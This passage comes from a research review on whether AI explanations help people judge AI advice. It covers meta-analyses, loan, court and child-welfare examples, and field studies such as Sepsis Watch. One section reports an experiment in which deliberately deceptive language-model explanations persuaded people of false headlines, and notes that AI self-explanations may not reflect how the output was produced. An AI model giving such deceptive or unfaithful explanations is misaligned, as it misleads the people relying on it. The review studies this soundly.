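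The two accounts are compatible. Cognitive forcing makes people put in effort they would otherwise avoid, while a well-chosen explanation reduces the effort they need. Together, they explain several earlier results. Highlighted words in a beer review don't show whether the AI has interpreted the review correctly, so a careful participant still has to read all of it. A pricing formula takes effort to read and doesn't alert people that an apartment has too many bathrooms. The warning in the fourth apartment experiment made that check almost effortless, and the third experiment made people think first.

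How hard the advice is to check depends on the reason the loan officer receives. If the reason is a missed payment in March, she can ask the applicant about it and look at his proof. If the reason is that his debt lowered his score by 3 points, she can check the arithmetic but not whether such a debt really makes people less likely to repay. Anyone can recognise the exit of a maze, but it takes years to find out whether a loan decision was right. So if explanations help by making advice easier to check, there is less reason to expect them to help her judge whether the debt matters.

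### What the pooled experiments show

Experiments differ in their tasks and scoring, so meta-analyses convert their results to a common scale before averaging them. Many use *Hedges' g*, the difference between two groups' average results divided by the typical spread of results within the groups (the standard deviation). If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

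*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that isolates the effect of explanations, covering 33 studies in which people chose from set answers.

| Source | Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
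|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Haag | Explained AI advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag | Explained AI advice against unexplained AI advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

AI advice clearly helps people, but on average they would do better to leave the task to either the person or the AI, whichever is better at it. Explanations add very little. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the effect in the last row is less than one percentage point.

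Even that may overstate the benefit. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear methods of assigning people to groups. The benefit of explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies. In low-risk studies it was only 0.05, which is not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure falls to 0.07, and its confidence interval includes zero. Feature attributions had a small positive effect (0.11) and counterfactuals had none (−0.02), but the differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance. These experiments tested only how well people made decisions with AI advice, so counterfactuals may still help applicants.

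The effect on trust is also modest. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, which means the two share about 4% of their variation. The paper calls this relationship "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by the scale the paper cites. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the correlation can't show how much of the trust was warranted.

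### Why the results vary

These averages combine very different results. The statistic I² estimates the share of the variation between results that is not due to chance. It is 78% for the trust studies and 98% for the comparison of human-AI teams with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. It is only 50% for Haag's comparison of explained with unexplained advice, and removing five unusual results lowers it to 15% but hardly changes the average. So explanations seem to have made little difference to overall accuracy in most of these experiments. But overall accuracy can stay the same while people follow both right and wrong advice more often, as they did in the study by Bansal and colleagues.

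*Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (Matschak, Ilja and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people sorted items by price with an AI's help. Explanations directly reduced harmful uses of the AI's advice, but they also increased people's trust in its competence, which worked against that benefit.

Whether people and AI do better together depends largely on which of them is better at the task. When people were better than the AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). They describe an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. They suggest this is because people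 who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. If so, explanations may help people least on the tasks they are bad at, where they most need help.

Feedback that lets people learn may also matter. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which people found out the correct answer after each decision. When people received explanations without this feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Explanations may be much more useful to people who can learn which kinds tend to accompany mistakes.

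This is a good reason not to treat the disappointing averages as final, but it is not yet evidence that feedback works. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Feedback is also hard to provide in lending, because results take years to arrive and there are none for applicants who were refused.

Haag suggests that *cognitive fit theory* also helps explain the variation. The theory holds that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits the task. Someone sorting images quickly may benefit from seeing which part of an image affected the AI's output, but has little use for a description of how the image would have had to differ to change that output. The theory is plausible, but researchers can attribute any failure to poor fit after the fact. A better test would be to predict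 in advance which explanation will suit which task.

### Explanations written by language models

Most of the pooled experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots, which explain their answers in fluent prose without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied these explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched people think aloud while using a language model to answer factual questions, then ran a controlled experiment with 308 participants. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong, as the highlighted words had done in the earlier research.

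A list of sources also made people rely less on wrong answers, as did an inconsistency within the explanation, such as two statements that couldn't both be true. Both findings fit the account that reliance depends on how much effort checking takes, since sources give people something to check and anyone who reads closely can notice a contradiction. However, contradictions are not a dependable safeguard, because a wrong explanation can be consistent.

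*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 589 people judged whether news headlines were true. An AI gave them its verdict, sometimes with an explanation, and some of the explanations were deliberately deceptive. The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and they increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict without an explanation.

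Participants found deceptive explanations less credible when the argument was logically invalid, meaning that the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons. Checking the logic doesn't protect people against a valid argument from a false premise, which they need outside knowledge to reject. Because the explanations were written to deceive, the experiment shows how much harm a misleading explanation can do, but not how often ordinary systems cause it. The risk is greater because even a convincing explanation that an AI system gives of its own output may not reflect how the system produced it.

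Explanations from language models help with some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support, including the AI's prediction alone. People performed best on written logic problems when they had a language model's explanations, but no single kind of support was best for every task. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant benefit from written arguments for law school admission questions. One possible reason is that a good argument about a logic problem contains everything a reader needs to check it. Readers can't check a prediction about a borrower's future this way, even if the explanation is well written.

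### Experts and their faith in numbers

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) examined whether people who understand AI are harder to mislead. They showed explanations of a robot's behaviour to people with and without a background in AI. Some explanations gave reasons in ordinary language, while others consisted of numbers from the robot's calculations, with no account of what they meant.

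Both groups placed unwarranted faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. People without an AI background tended to see numbers as a sign of intelligence, while people with one tended to think they could use the numbers to diagnose the robot's behaviour, even when they couldn't say what the numbers meant. Technical training can give people new reasons to trust an explanation they don't understand. Similarly, Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust in models despite understanding some of the mathematics.

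If a bank's own data scientists find the table of attributions convincing, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would help anyone notice a faulty score.

### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Most of the designs described so far give a recommendation and then justify it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller argues against this approach because people can only accept or reject the recommendation, and an explanation that argues for one answer gives them little help in considering others. He proposes *evaluative AI*, in which people think of the possible answers themselves and the system provides evidence for and against each.

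In the loan example, the officer could ask for the evidence for and against the view that the applicant will repay, instead of being shown "refuse". The system would list his income as evidence for, and his debt and the missed payment as evidence against. She might then add to the list that he was changing banks in March, a fact that has no place in the score.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea of giving people evidence for and against each option. People given this evidence made more accurate decisions, and relied less on the AI, than people given a recommendation with an explanation. They also did better than people given an explanation but no recommendation. However, they underrelied on the AI slightly more than people given a recommendation. The results are encouraging, but Miller was testing his own proposal, and one set of experiments can't show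 how well it works elsewhere.

In an earlier pilot study for their main experiment, Bansal and colleagues asked 150 people to judge 50 beer reviews. One group saw highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, and another saw words for both answers in different colours. People who saw words for both answers overrelied on the AI less, but they were also less accurate. This result is less favourable to Miller's proposal, though the pilot did not fully test it because everyone still saw the AI's recommendation. It suggests that showing evidence for both answers can reduce overreliance without improving decisions overall.

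The proposal is also least attractive when the AI is much better at the task than the person, because withholding its recommendation removes the most useful piece of information. And the same model that would have made the recommendation supplies the evidence, so if it gives too much weight to missed payments, it will present them as strong evidence. The officer is freer to disagree, but she still needs a reason to doubt the list.

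### Who takes part, and how few papers test anyone

In the studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined, the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, reports that researchers have also mostly used simple models. Such studies are cheap to run and make it easy to isolate the effect of an explanation. But a loan officer who uses the same score for years could learn its patterns or stop reading its explanations. Professionals also have knowledge, time pressure and responsibilities that online participants lack.

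The low stakes are a more basic problem. Jacovi and colleagues use a definition under which trust exists only where a person accepts a risk, and someone who judges beer reviews for a small payment risks almost nothing. The researchers examined a popular collection of seven text datasets for testing explanations and concluded that only two or three involved both enough effort to make people depend on the AI and possible harm if the AI was wrong. They argue that asking participants whether they trust an AI on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

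Low stakes could distort the results in either direction. People with more to lose may check advice more carefully, as the better-paid participants in the maze studies did. But they may also follow it more readily. A loan officer who goes against the score, for example, has to defend her decision if the borrower defaults.

Most explanation methods have not been tested with people, so it is unknown whether they help anyone make better decisions. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that 128 of them, or 0.7%, had tested an explanation method with people. The search relied on keywords, so it may have missed some studies, and it included papers that only mention explainability in passing. The analysis of three leading machine learning conferences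 described earlier gave a higher figure, 11%.

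## Experiments with people affected by AI decisions

When a bank uses AI to score loan applications, the loan officer can accept or overrule the score, but the applicant can only live with the bank's decision or challenge it. The applicant did not choose the system and may have good reason to resist its output. An explanation that helps the officer use the score well may be of no use to the applicant, and one that satisfies the applicant may discourage a complaint that would have succeeded. Experiments with affected people therefore have to test whether explanations help them accept correct decisions and challenge mistaken ones.

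Researchers have mostly studied the people who use AI tools rather than the people affected by the decisions. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how AI assistance affected the people whose cases it helped to handle. Evaluators asked the tools' operators how much time they had saved and whether they liked the output. Experimenters can't refuse people real loans for the sake of research, so most ask participants to imagine a decision or to judge one about a fictional person.

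### What makes a procedure seem fair

People can get a bad outcome and still think the procedure was fair. Psychologists who study courts and workplaces therefore separate *distributive justice* (whether people got the outcome they deserved) from several aspects of how the decision-maker treated them.

| Component | What researchers ask | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Could the person express their views? | The applicant can explain that he was changing banks in March |
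| Consistency | Did everyone face the same rules? | His colleague also lost a point for her missed payment |
| Respect | Did the decision-maker treat the person with dignity? | The loan officer listens when he disputes the record |
| Information | Was the explanation candid, thorough and suited to the person? | The letter mentions the missed payment |

Some researchers count all of these components as procedural fairness, while others treat respect and information as separate kinds of justice. In studies of human decisions, the components tend to be correlated. A thorough explanation helps people judge the procedure, and people who consider the procedure fair are more likely to consider the outcome fair.

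A clear explanation may not be enough to make a decision seem fair. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), a pilot study, found a correlation of 0.78 between how fair people thought a procedure was and how trustworthy they thought the decision-maker was. Procedural fairness had a correlation of only 0.23 with how well they understood the explanation, which was not statistically significant. Participants who knew more about AI also gave higher ratings for fairness and trustworthiness. A bank that tested its letters explaining decisions on customers who know about AI might therefore overestimate how fair the letters would seem to everyone else.

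*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) reports an experiment in which 267 people considered loan decisions. Explanations improved their ratings of the information, while a chance to contest the decision improved their ratings of the procedure. There was no evidence that human oversight affected either rating. People thus seem to want explanations and a chance to contest decisions for different reasons, so a bank can't expect one to replace the other.

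Perceived fairness can also depend on perceived accuracy. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but that the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. People seemed to consider human judges fairer mainly because they believed them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they doubted that an AI judge would let people have their say. If explanations make a procedure seem fairer by making it seem more accurate, they could mislead people about a system that makes many mistakes.

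### Four ways of explaining a refusal

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) was an early study of how affected people might react to the explanations that computer scientists were developing. The researchers wrote fictional cases about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, all ending badly for the person concerned. Each case came with either no explanation or one of four kinds: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, a description of a similar past customer, or statistics about people of the same age, gender or occupation.

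In the laboratory, 19 people thought aloud about 15 cases each. Several objected to any judgment based on statistics about other people, however well the system explained it. One complained that a demographic explanation was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Another found a decision understandable from the company's point of view but "not fair at all really". Better explanations would not remove these objections, because the participants understood the decisions but still disapproved of them.

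The researchers then recruited 325 people online and divided them into five groups, each shown only one kind of explanation or none. The differences between the scenarios outweighed any effect of the explanations. In a further experiment, 65 people read about four lenders or insurers that had turned applicants down, each giving a different kind of explanation. This time the kind of explanation affected how just the decisions seemed. A real applicant usually receives one letter and has nothing to compare it with, so the first online experiment is closer to everyday life. Studies that show people several explanations side by side may exaggerate how much the choice matters.

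Binns and colleagues also dropped the questions about voice because people in early tests had trouble saying whether they could express their views to a computer in an imaginary case. But participants in the laboratory raised the subject themselves, and one complained that an automated system left "no sense of negotiation". The ratings may therefore have missed something important to participants.

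In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge and colleagues tested similar kinds of explanation on a model that predicted reoffending. Participants considered some kinds less fair than others, even though all of them described the same model. Some kinds made it easier to notice a fault in the model as a whole, while others made it easier to notice unequal treatment in a particular case. Participants' existing views about algorithms also affected their judgments. A bank could therefore make its score look fairer by changing how its letters explain the score, without changing the formula.

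*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) examined how people's impressions of an AI's fairness affect their reliance on it. Participants acted as users of the AI, reading short biographies along with its prediction of each person's occupation. When the explanation highlighted gendered words, participants considered the AI less fair and overruled it more often. When it highlighted words relevant to the job, they followed it more. Neither version helped them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Highlighting gendered words led them to overrule predictions that fitted gender stereotypes, while highlighting relevant words led them to let stereotyped mistakes stand. An explanation can therefore make a system look fairer while the people in the biographies are treated no better.

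### Explanations with little or no content

Some of the benefit of an explanation may come simply from receiving one. In a 1978 psychology experiment, a researcher approached 120 people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

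In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether empty explanations increase trust in a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a fictional mother. Ten received no explanations, ten received real ones, and ten received empty ones, for example that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten given empty explanations and all ten given real ones.

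The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group that received no explanation chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, all the participants had a background in information technology, and choosing lunch is a low-stakes decision. However, the study shows why researchers should compare a real explanation with an empty one. Otherwise they can't tell whether people respond to an explanation's content or to the courtesy of being given one.

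*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether explanations written by a language model helped people judge how large a predictive model's error was. Participants were right 45% of the time with no written explanation, 48% with the correct one and 46% with one that actually belonged to a different case, and these differences were not significant. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence, although the evidence was borderline for the mismatched ones. These participants were judging a model and had nothing at stake, but the result suggests that a fluent refusal letter could make an applicant surer that he understands the decision even if its reasons came from someone else's file.

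The largest of these experiments suggests that the content of an explanation does matter to people judging official decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three rejection letters from public authorities, one each to an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a daycare place, and a student who wanted to join a master's programme. The letters either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

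Some letters gave no reasons, and some gave the empty reason that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations". Others stated the general rule. The most detailed ones added either the cause of the refusal or a counterfactual. Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added compared with giving none.

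| Reason in the letter | Decision by an official | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Cause | 0.82 | 1.22 |

An empty reason had almost half the effect of a real cause when an official made the decision, but only about a quarter when a machine did. People seem to give officials more credit than machines for unstated reasons. In the university case, an official's empty reason worked about as well as reasons specific to the student.

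Reasons about the individual case also reduced the advantage of human decision-makers. When the letters contained no such reasons, participants rated automated decisions more than 0.47 points lower than human ones. The gap fell to 0.21 points when the letters gave a counterfactual and 0.17 when they gave a cause. This supports giving people individual reasons and is encouraging for authorities that want to automate decisions. But participants could not check whether the reasons were true, so specific but false reasons might have worked just as well, and an organisation could gain by inventing them.

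### The court-ruling experiment

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release, describes an experiment that researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced in November 2026. The participants, 859 UK adults, imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received a *process explanation* of how the AI worked, another received an *outcome explanation* of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

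Explanations raised *cognitive trust*, or confidence that the process was reliable, from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. *Affective trust*, the emotional side of trust, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with a process explanation and 4.33 with an outcome explanation.

These are large changes, but explanations only moved cognitive trust from clear distrust to roughly neutral (4 is the middle of the seven-point scale), and affective trust remained below the middle. On average, people who received explanations were still more inclined to appeal than not. The headline of the ResponseSource release, that people trust such rulings if someone explains the AI, therefore overstates the results.

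The researchers attribute the increase in trust to procedural fairness, and above all to respect, which accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. To calculate such a share, researchers usually multiply how much an explanation raises ratings of respect by how much more trust people report for each additional point of respect, then divide by the total rise in trust. For example, if an explanation raised ratings of respect by 1.5 points and each point went with 0.6 points more trust, respect would account for 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 points of the 1.4-point rise in cognitive trust, or 64%.

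If experimenters randomly choose who receives an explanation, they can test whether explanations make people feel more respected. It is harder to show that feeling respected increases trust, because experimenters don't randomly choose who feels respected. People who already trusted the court may have felt more respected for that reason, or a good general impression may have raised both ratings. The percentage is therefore good evidence that respect and trust went together, but weaker evidence that respect produced the trust.

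### Greater legitimacy or fewer justified appeals

One can welcome the fall in people's intention to appeal as a gain in legitimacy. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, thinks explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand a decision. Nobody benefits when people appeal only because a court didn't explain its ruling. If the ruling is correct and the loser can see why, accepting it saves everyone a costly second case.

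Courts discover their mistakes through appeals, and *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes the option of appealing to a human judge as an important safeguard. If explanations discourage people from appealing wrong rulings, the court will look more legitimate while correcting fewer errors. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* gives two reasons to let people contest rulings: to correct errors and to respect people's dignity. Someone who understands a ruling and freely accepts it keeps their dignity, but someone who gives up a good appeal because the court was polite loses the chance to have the error corrected.

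The effect of the process explanation gives some support to the more worrying interpretation. It lowered intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for the outcome explanation, although it described how the AI worked and not how it had handled the participant's case. Knowing that a system is generally reliable gives people some reason to expect a correct ruling, but it doesn't show whether their own ruling contains a mistake. The finding about respect also fits this interpretation, since a court can treat someone respectfully and still rule incorrectly.

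The average effect of explanations on appeals doesn't show whose appeals change. If 100 people lose in court, 80 of them correctly and 20 because of an error, and half of each group appeals without an explanation, there are 50 appeals. Explanations might reduce that total to 35, but the drop could come entirely from people who lost correctly, or partly from people who lost because of an error.

| | Appeals against the 80 correct rulings | Appeals against the 20 mistaken rulings | Total |
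|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Explanations help people tell the rulings apart | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Explanations discourage everyone equally | 28 | 7 | 35 |

In the second row, explanations prevent 20 pointless appeals and reveal five more errors. In the third, three more people accept a mistaken ruling, and a survey might show that they feel better about it. The ResponseSource release describes an unfavourable ruling but doesn't mention separate correct and mistaken versions, so the results it reports fit both patterns.

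To test whether explanations help people judge rulings or only make them more compliant, an experiment would have to vary both whether the ruling was correct and whether participants received an explanation. Participants would also need a way to spot the mistake. For instance, they could read a short case file containing a proof of payment, and then a ruling that treats the bill as unpaid. The researchers would then compare how much explanations changed the number of appeals against correct and mistaken rulings. If both fell by the same amount, the explanations would have made people more compliant without making them better at judging their rulings.

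Such an experiment should also include an explanation that contains no information, to separate the effect of content from the effect of courtesy. It should vary whether a real explanation mentions the disputed fact, since a letter that mentions only income would not help the refused loan applicant find the error in his file. Participants could pay a small fee to appeal and receive a larger sum if they win, because ticking a box for "likely to appeal" costs them nothing. They would still be playing a part, but the researchers would know which of them should have appealed.

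Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that affected people need justifications as well as descriptions of how a system works, and that justifications shape whether people intend to accept or contest a decision. A justification gives someone who loses a case something definite to dispute, such as the claim that they left a bill unpaid. But it also argues for the ruling, so it may persuade people who should have objected. An experiment that included mistaken rulings could show which effect is stronger.

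### Who gets the blame

In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), Lima and colleagues argue that explanations can also shift responsibility for a bad decision away from the people who designed the system. If a system seems to give reasons for what it does, people may treat it as an agent that can deserve blame, and pay less attention to its developers. Explanations can also make affected people seem to have control, because once they have learned what would change the outcome, it is easy to hold them responsible for not changing it. Lima and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by using both the algorithm and affected people as scapegoats, and they call for binding regulation to prevent it.

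The refused applicant could end up in this position. The bank tells him that €5,000 more income would have been enough. If he fails to find a better-paid job and the bank refuses him again, the second refusal looks like his fault, although a mistake in the bank's records caused both. The advice left him to make up for the bank's error by earning more. Anyone who knows only about the advice, including his family, may think he had a fair chance.

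When Binns and colleagues interviewed people about automated decisions, participants considered an outcome undeserved if they thought the person could not have acted differently. One participant approved of a loan refusal because the lender had told the applicant what income or loan amount would have succeeded. Another thought that drivers with many accidents deserved expensive insurance unless they had just been unlucky. The interviews covered 19 people and were not about blame in particular, but they suggest that a counterfactual can make a refusal seem more deserved by pointing to something the person could have done.

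The daycare letters in the German experiment may show a limit to this effect. The counterfactual version told the mother that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further from home. The causal version told her that the centres she had chosen had no free places. Participants rated the causal version about 0.4 points fairer. They may have disliked the authority presenting a shortage of places as the result of her choice, although Henning and Langenbach did not test this. The other two scenarios showed no significant difference between counterfactual and causal explanations.

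Experiments on blame offer little support for the idea that explanations protect developers. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha report three studies with 1,153 participants in total. Whether an AI system could explain itself did not affect how much people blamed the system, its designers or its users for harm. People blamed designers and users more when they considered the system's conduct unfair or harmful, but these judgments had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system itself.

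This is evidence against one part of the earlier argument, which the same three researchers had helped to make. It doesn't test the part about affected people, because the studies did not measure how much participants blamed the person who was harmed. To test that part, researchers could show participants the same refusal with no explanation, with its cause, or with advice on how to succeed next time, and then ask how responsible the applicant, the bank and the developer each were. They would also have to vary whether the applicant could realistically follow the advice, since the injustice that Lima and colleagues fear is blaming people for not taking an opportunity they never had.

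## Field studies of explanations in working systems

Field researchers watch people use AI advice at work, where a nurse or loan officer has other cases waiting, colleagues she can ask and a manager who may count how often she disagrees with the software.

Field studies seldom show what caused a result, because they often lack a comparison group that worked without explanations. Each study also covers only one or a few workplaces, and those that admit researchers may be unusually open. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, note that public agencies rarely let researchers in.

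### A sepsis alarm that gives no reasons

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection and the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the US. Duke University's hospital built a system called Sepsis Watch to catch it early in the emergency department. Every hour, a deep learning model estimates each adult patient's risk from their medical history, vital signs and test results. Patients with a risk above 60% appear in red on a tablet, and a nurse phones the emergency doctor about each of them. The doctor decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis.

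In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), Sendak, Futoma and colleagues describe how the hospital introduced the system. They were part of the team that developed and evaluated it, so they were judging their own work, but an independently funded anthropologist also studied the project through 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation.

The team did not try to explain the model's scores. Experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, and the rules call for standard treatment whatever the cause, so it was unclear what a good explanation would contain. Doctors also use blood test results without knowing exactly how the laboratory produces them.

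Instead, the team tried to earn trust by testing the model on the hospital's own records, where it caught more cases early than any other method they tested. They showed staff individual cases that the model had caught or missed. A one-page sheet, inspired by medicine labels, described the model's purpose and performance and stated that it gave no rationale for high scores. Before the launch, the system ran silently for three months while clinicians who had helped design it got to know its behaviour. The team also registered a clinical trial and discussed turning the system off if it didn't lead to improvements.

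The nurses still had to convince the doctors, who didn't see the tablet. Only about one in five high-risk warnings was correct, so a doctor had good reason to ask why the nurse was calling. The designers hadn't planned for this. Nurses began reading the patient's record before they phoned so they could answer questions.

The doctor therefore received an explanation from the nurse, about the patient rather than the model. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs need not be explainable but clinical decisions must be, and that getting from an output to a decision takes a lot of work. The nurse's reasons may not accurately explain the score, because the model may have reacted to something else in the record. They are still useful because the doctor can check them by examining the patient. However, a nurse who already knows the score may search the record for reasons to support it.

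Staff may have trusted the model too much at first, but they adjusted with experience. Two months into the pilot, the team released a new version of the screen in response to comments. The case shows how a hospital got its staff to use an unexplained model, but not whether patients benefited, because the trial was still running when the paper appeared.

*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let doctors understand how it reaches its recommendations, so that they can compare its reasoning with their own and improve their practice. Sepsis Watch can't help doctors in this way. The hospital relied on monthly reviews of individual cases to improve how doctors diagnose sepsis.

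Other doctors have found it harder to work with AI that gives no reasons. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer and lung cancer and to estimate bone age. The results often differed from the radiologists' first judgments and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly took the results into account, by investigating how a result related to what they had seen themselves. Opaque results therefore seem most useful to people who have the time and means to look into them.

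### Guessing the score in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, recommend whether to investigate reports of suspected child abuse or neglect, and their supervisors decide. Both have used a predictive model since August 2016, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The model scores each case from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. If the score is 18 or higher, the supervisor must follow a special procedure to decide against an investigation.

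Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. The county publishes documents about the tool's design but deliberately told its own staff very little, because the designers and administrators feared that staff would adjust the data to get the score they wanted. Most participants had used the tool for years without knowing what it was based on, and one screener asked the researchers whether they knew.

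Staff tried together to work out how the tool scored cases. Screeners bet informally on what a score would be before running the tool, and they discussed surprising scores across the office, although the rules assigned each case to one screener and one supervisor. Some made their own counterfactual explanations by leaving a relative out of the calculation, running it again with the relative included, and comparing the two scores. The secrecy hadn't stopped them from changing the inputs, though they did so to learn how the tool worked.

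Their theories were only partly right. They knew that earlier reports about a family raised the score. But they thought it rose with the number of people on a case, when in fact a larger number of children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data.

Staff corrected the tool's scores using facts it didn't have. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but they investigated because of a relative who was visiting the child. Researchers can't observe this in experiments where the AI has all the relevant information.

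Trust in the tool explains only some of the staff's behaviour. An internal team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode high scores, and some staff admitted following a score against their own judgment. One screener said that the tool had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score, saying "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the mandatory level. In an experiment this would count as reliance on AI advice, but here it was at least partly a response to pressure from management, which a better explanation of the score would not have removed. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnography of an agency in Wisconsin, also describes staff using algorithms under legislative and organisational pressures.

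Several people in Allegheny wanted to know which factors mattered most, or to try out different inputs. But screeners objected to one kind of explanation tried for *Sibyl* (2021), a set of explanation screens for child welfare. They said that showing the histories of similar past cases could lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies, and the designers left the histories out of the decision-making tool.

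Although staff complained about the score, a 2026 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues found that its introduction reduced the gaps between black and white children in investigations and removals from home. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) found that following the tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than staff produced when using it. In one of its two analyses the tool alone was more accurate, and in the other staff using the tool were. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2025), a separate study, found that hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21% when staff had an algorithm's support. None of these studies isolated the effect of explanations, but the Allegheny results suggest that people can make good use of a score they don't fully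 understand if they know things it leaves out and can overrule it.

### Fraud analysts and real purchases

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested explanations by having three professional fraud analysts review past purchases from a large online retailer. Although this was an experiment, it kept much of the analysts' real job. The retailer's model gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves most purchases that score below 500 and rejects those above 617, and analysts review the ones in between. As in their normal work, the analysts in the experiment could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague, and about 15% of the purchases were fraudulent.

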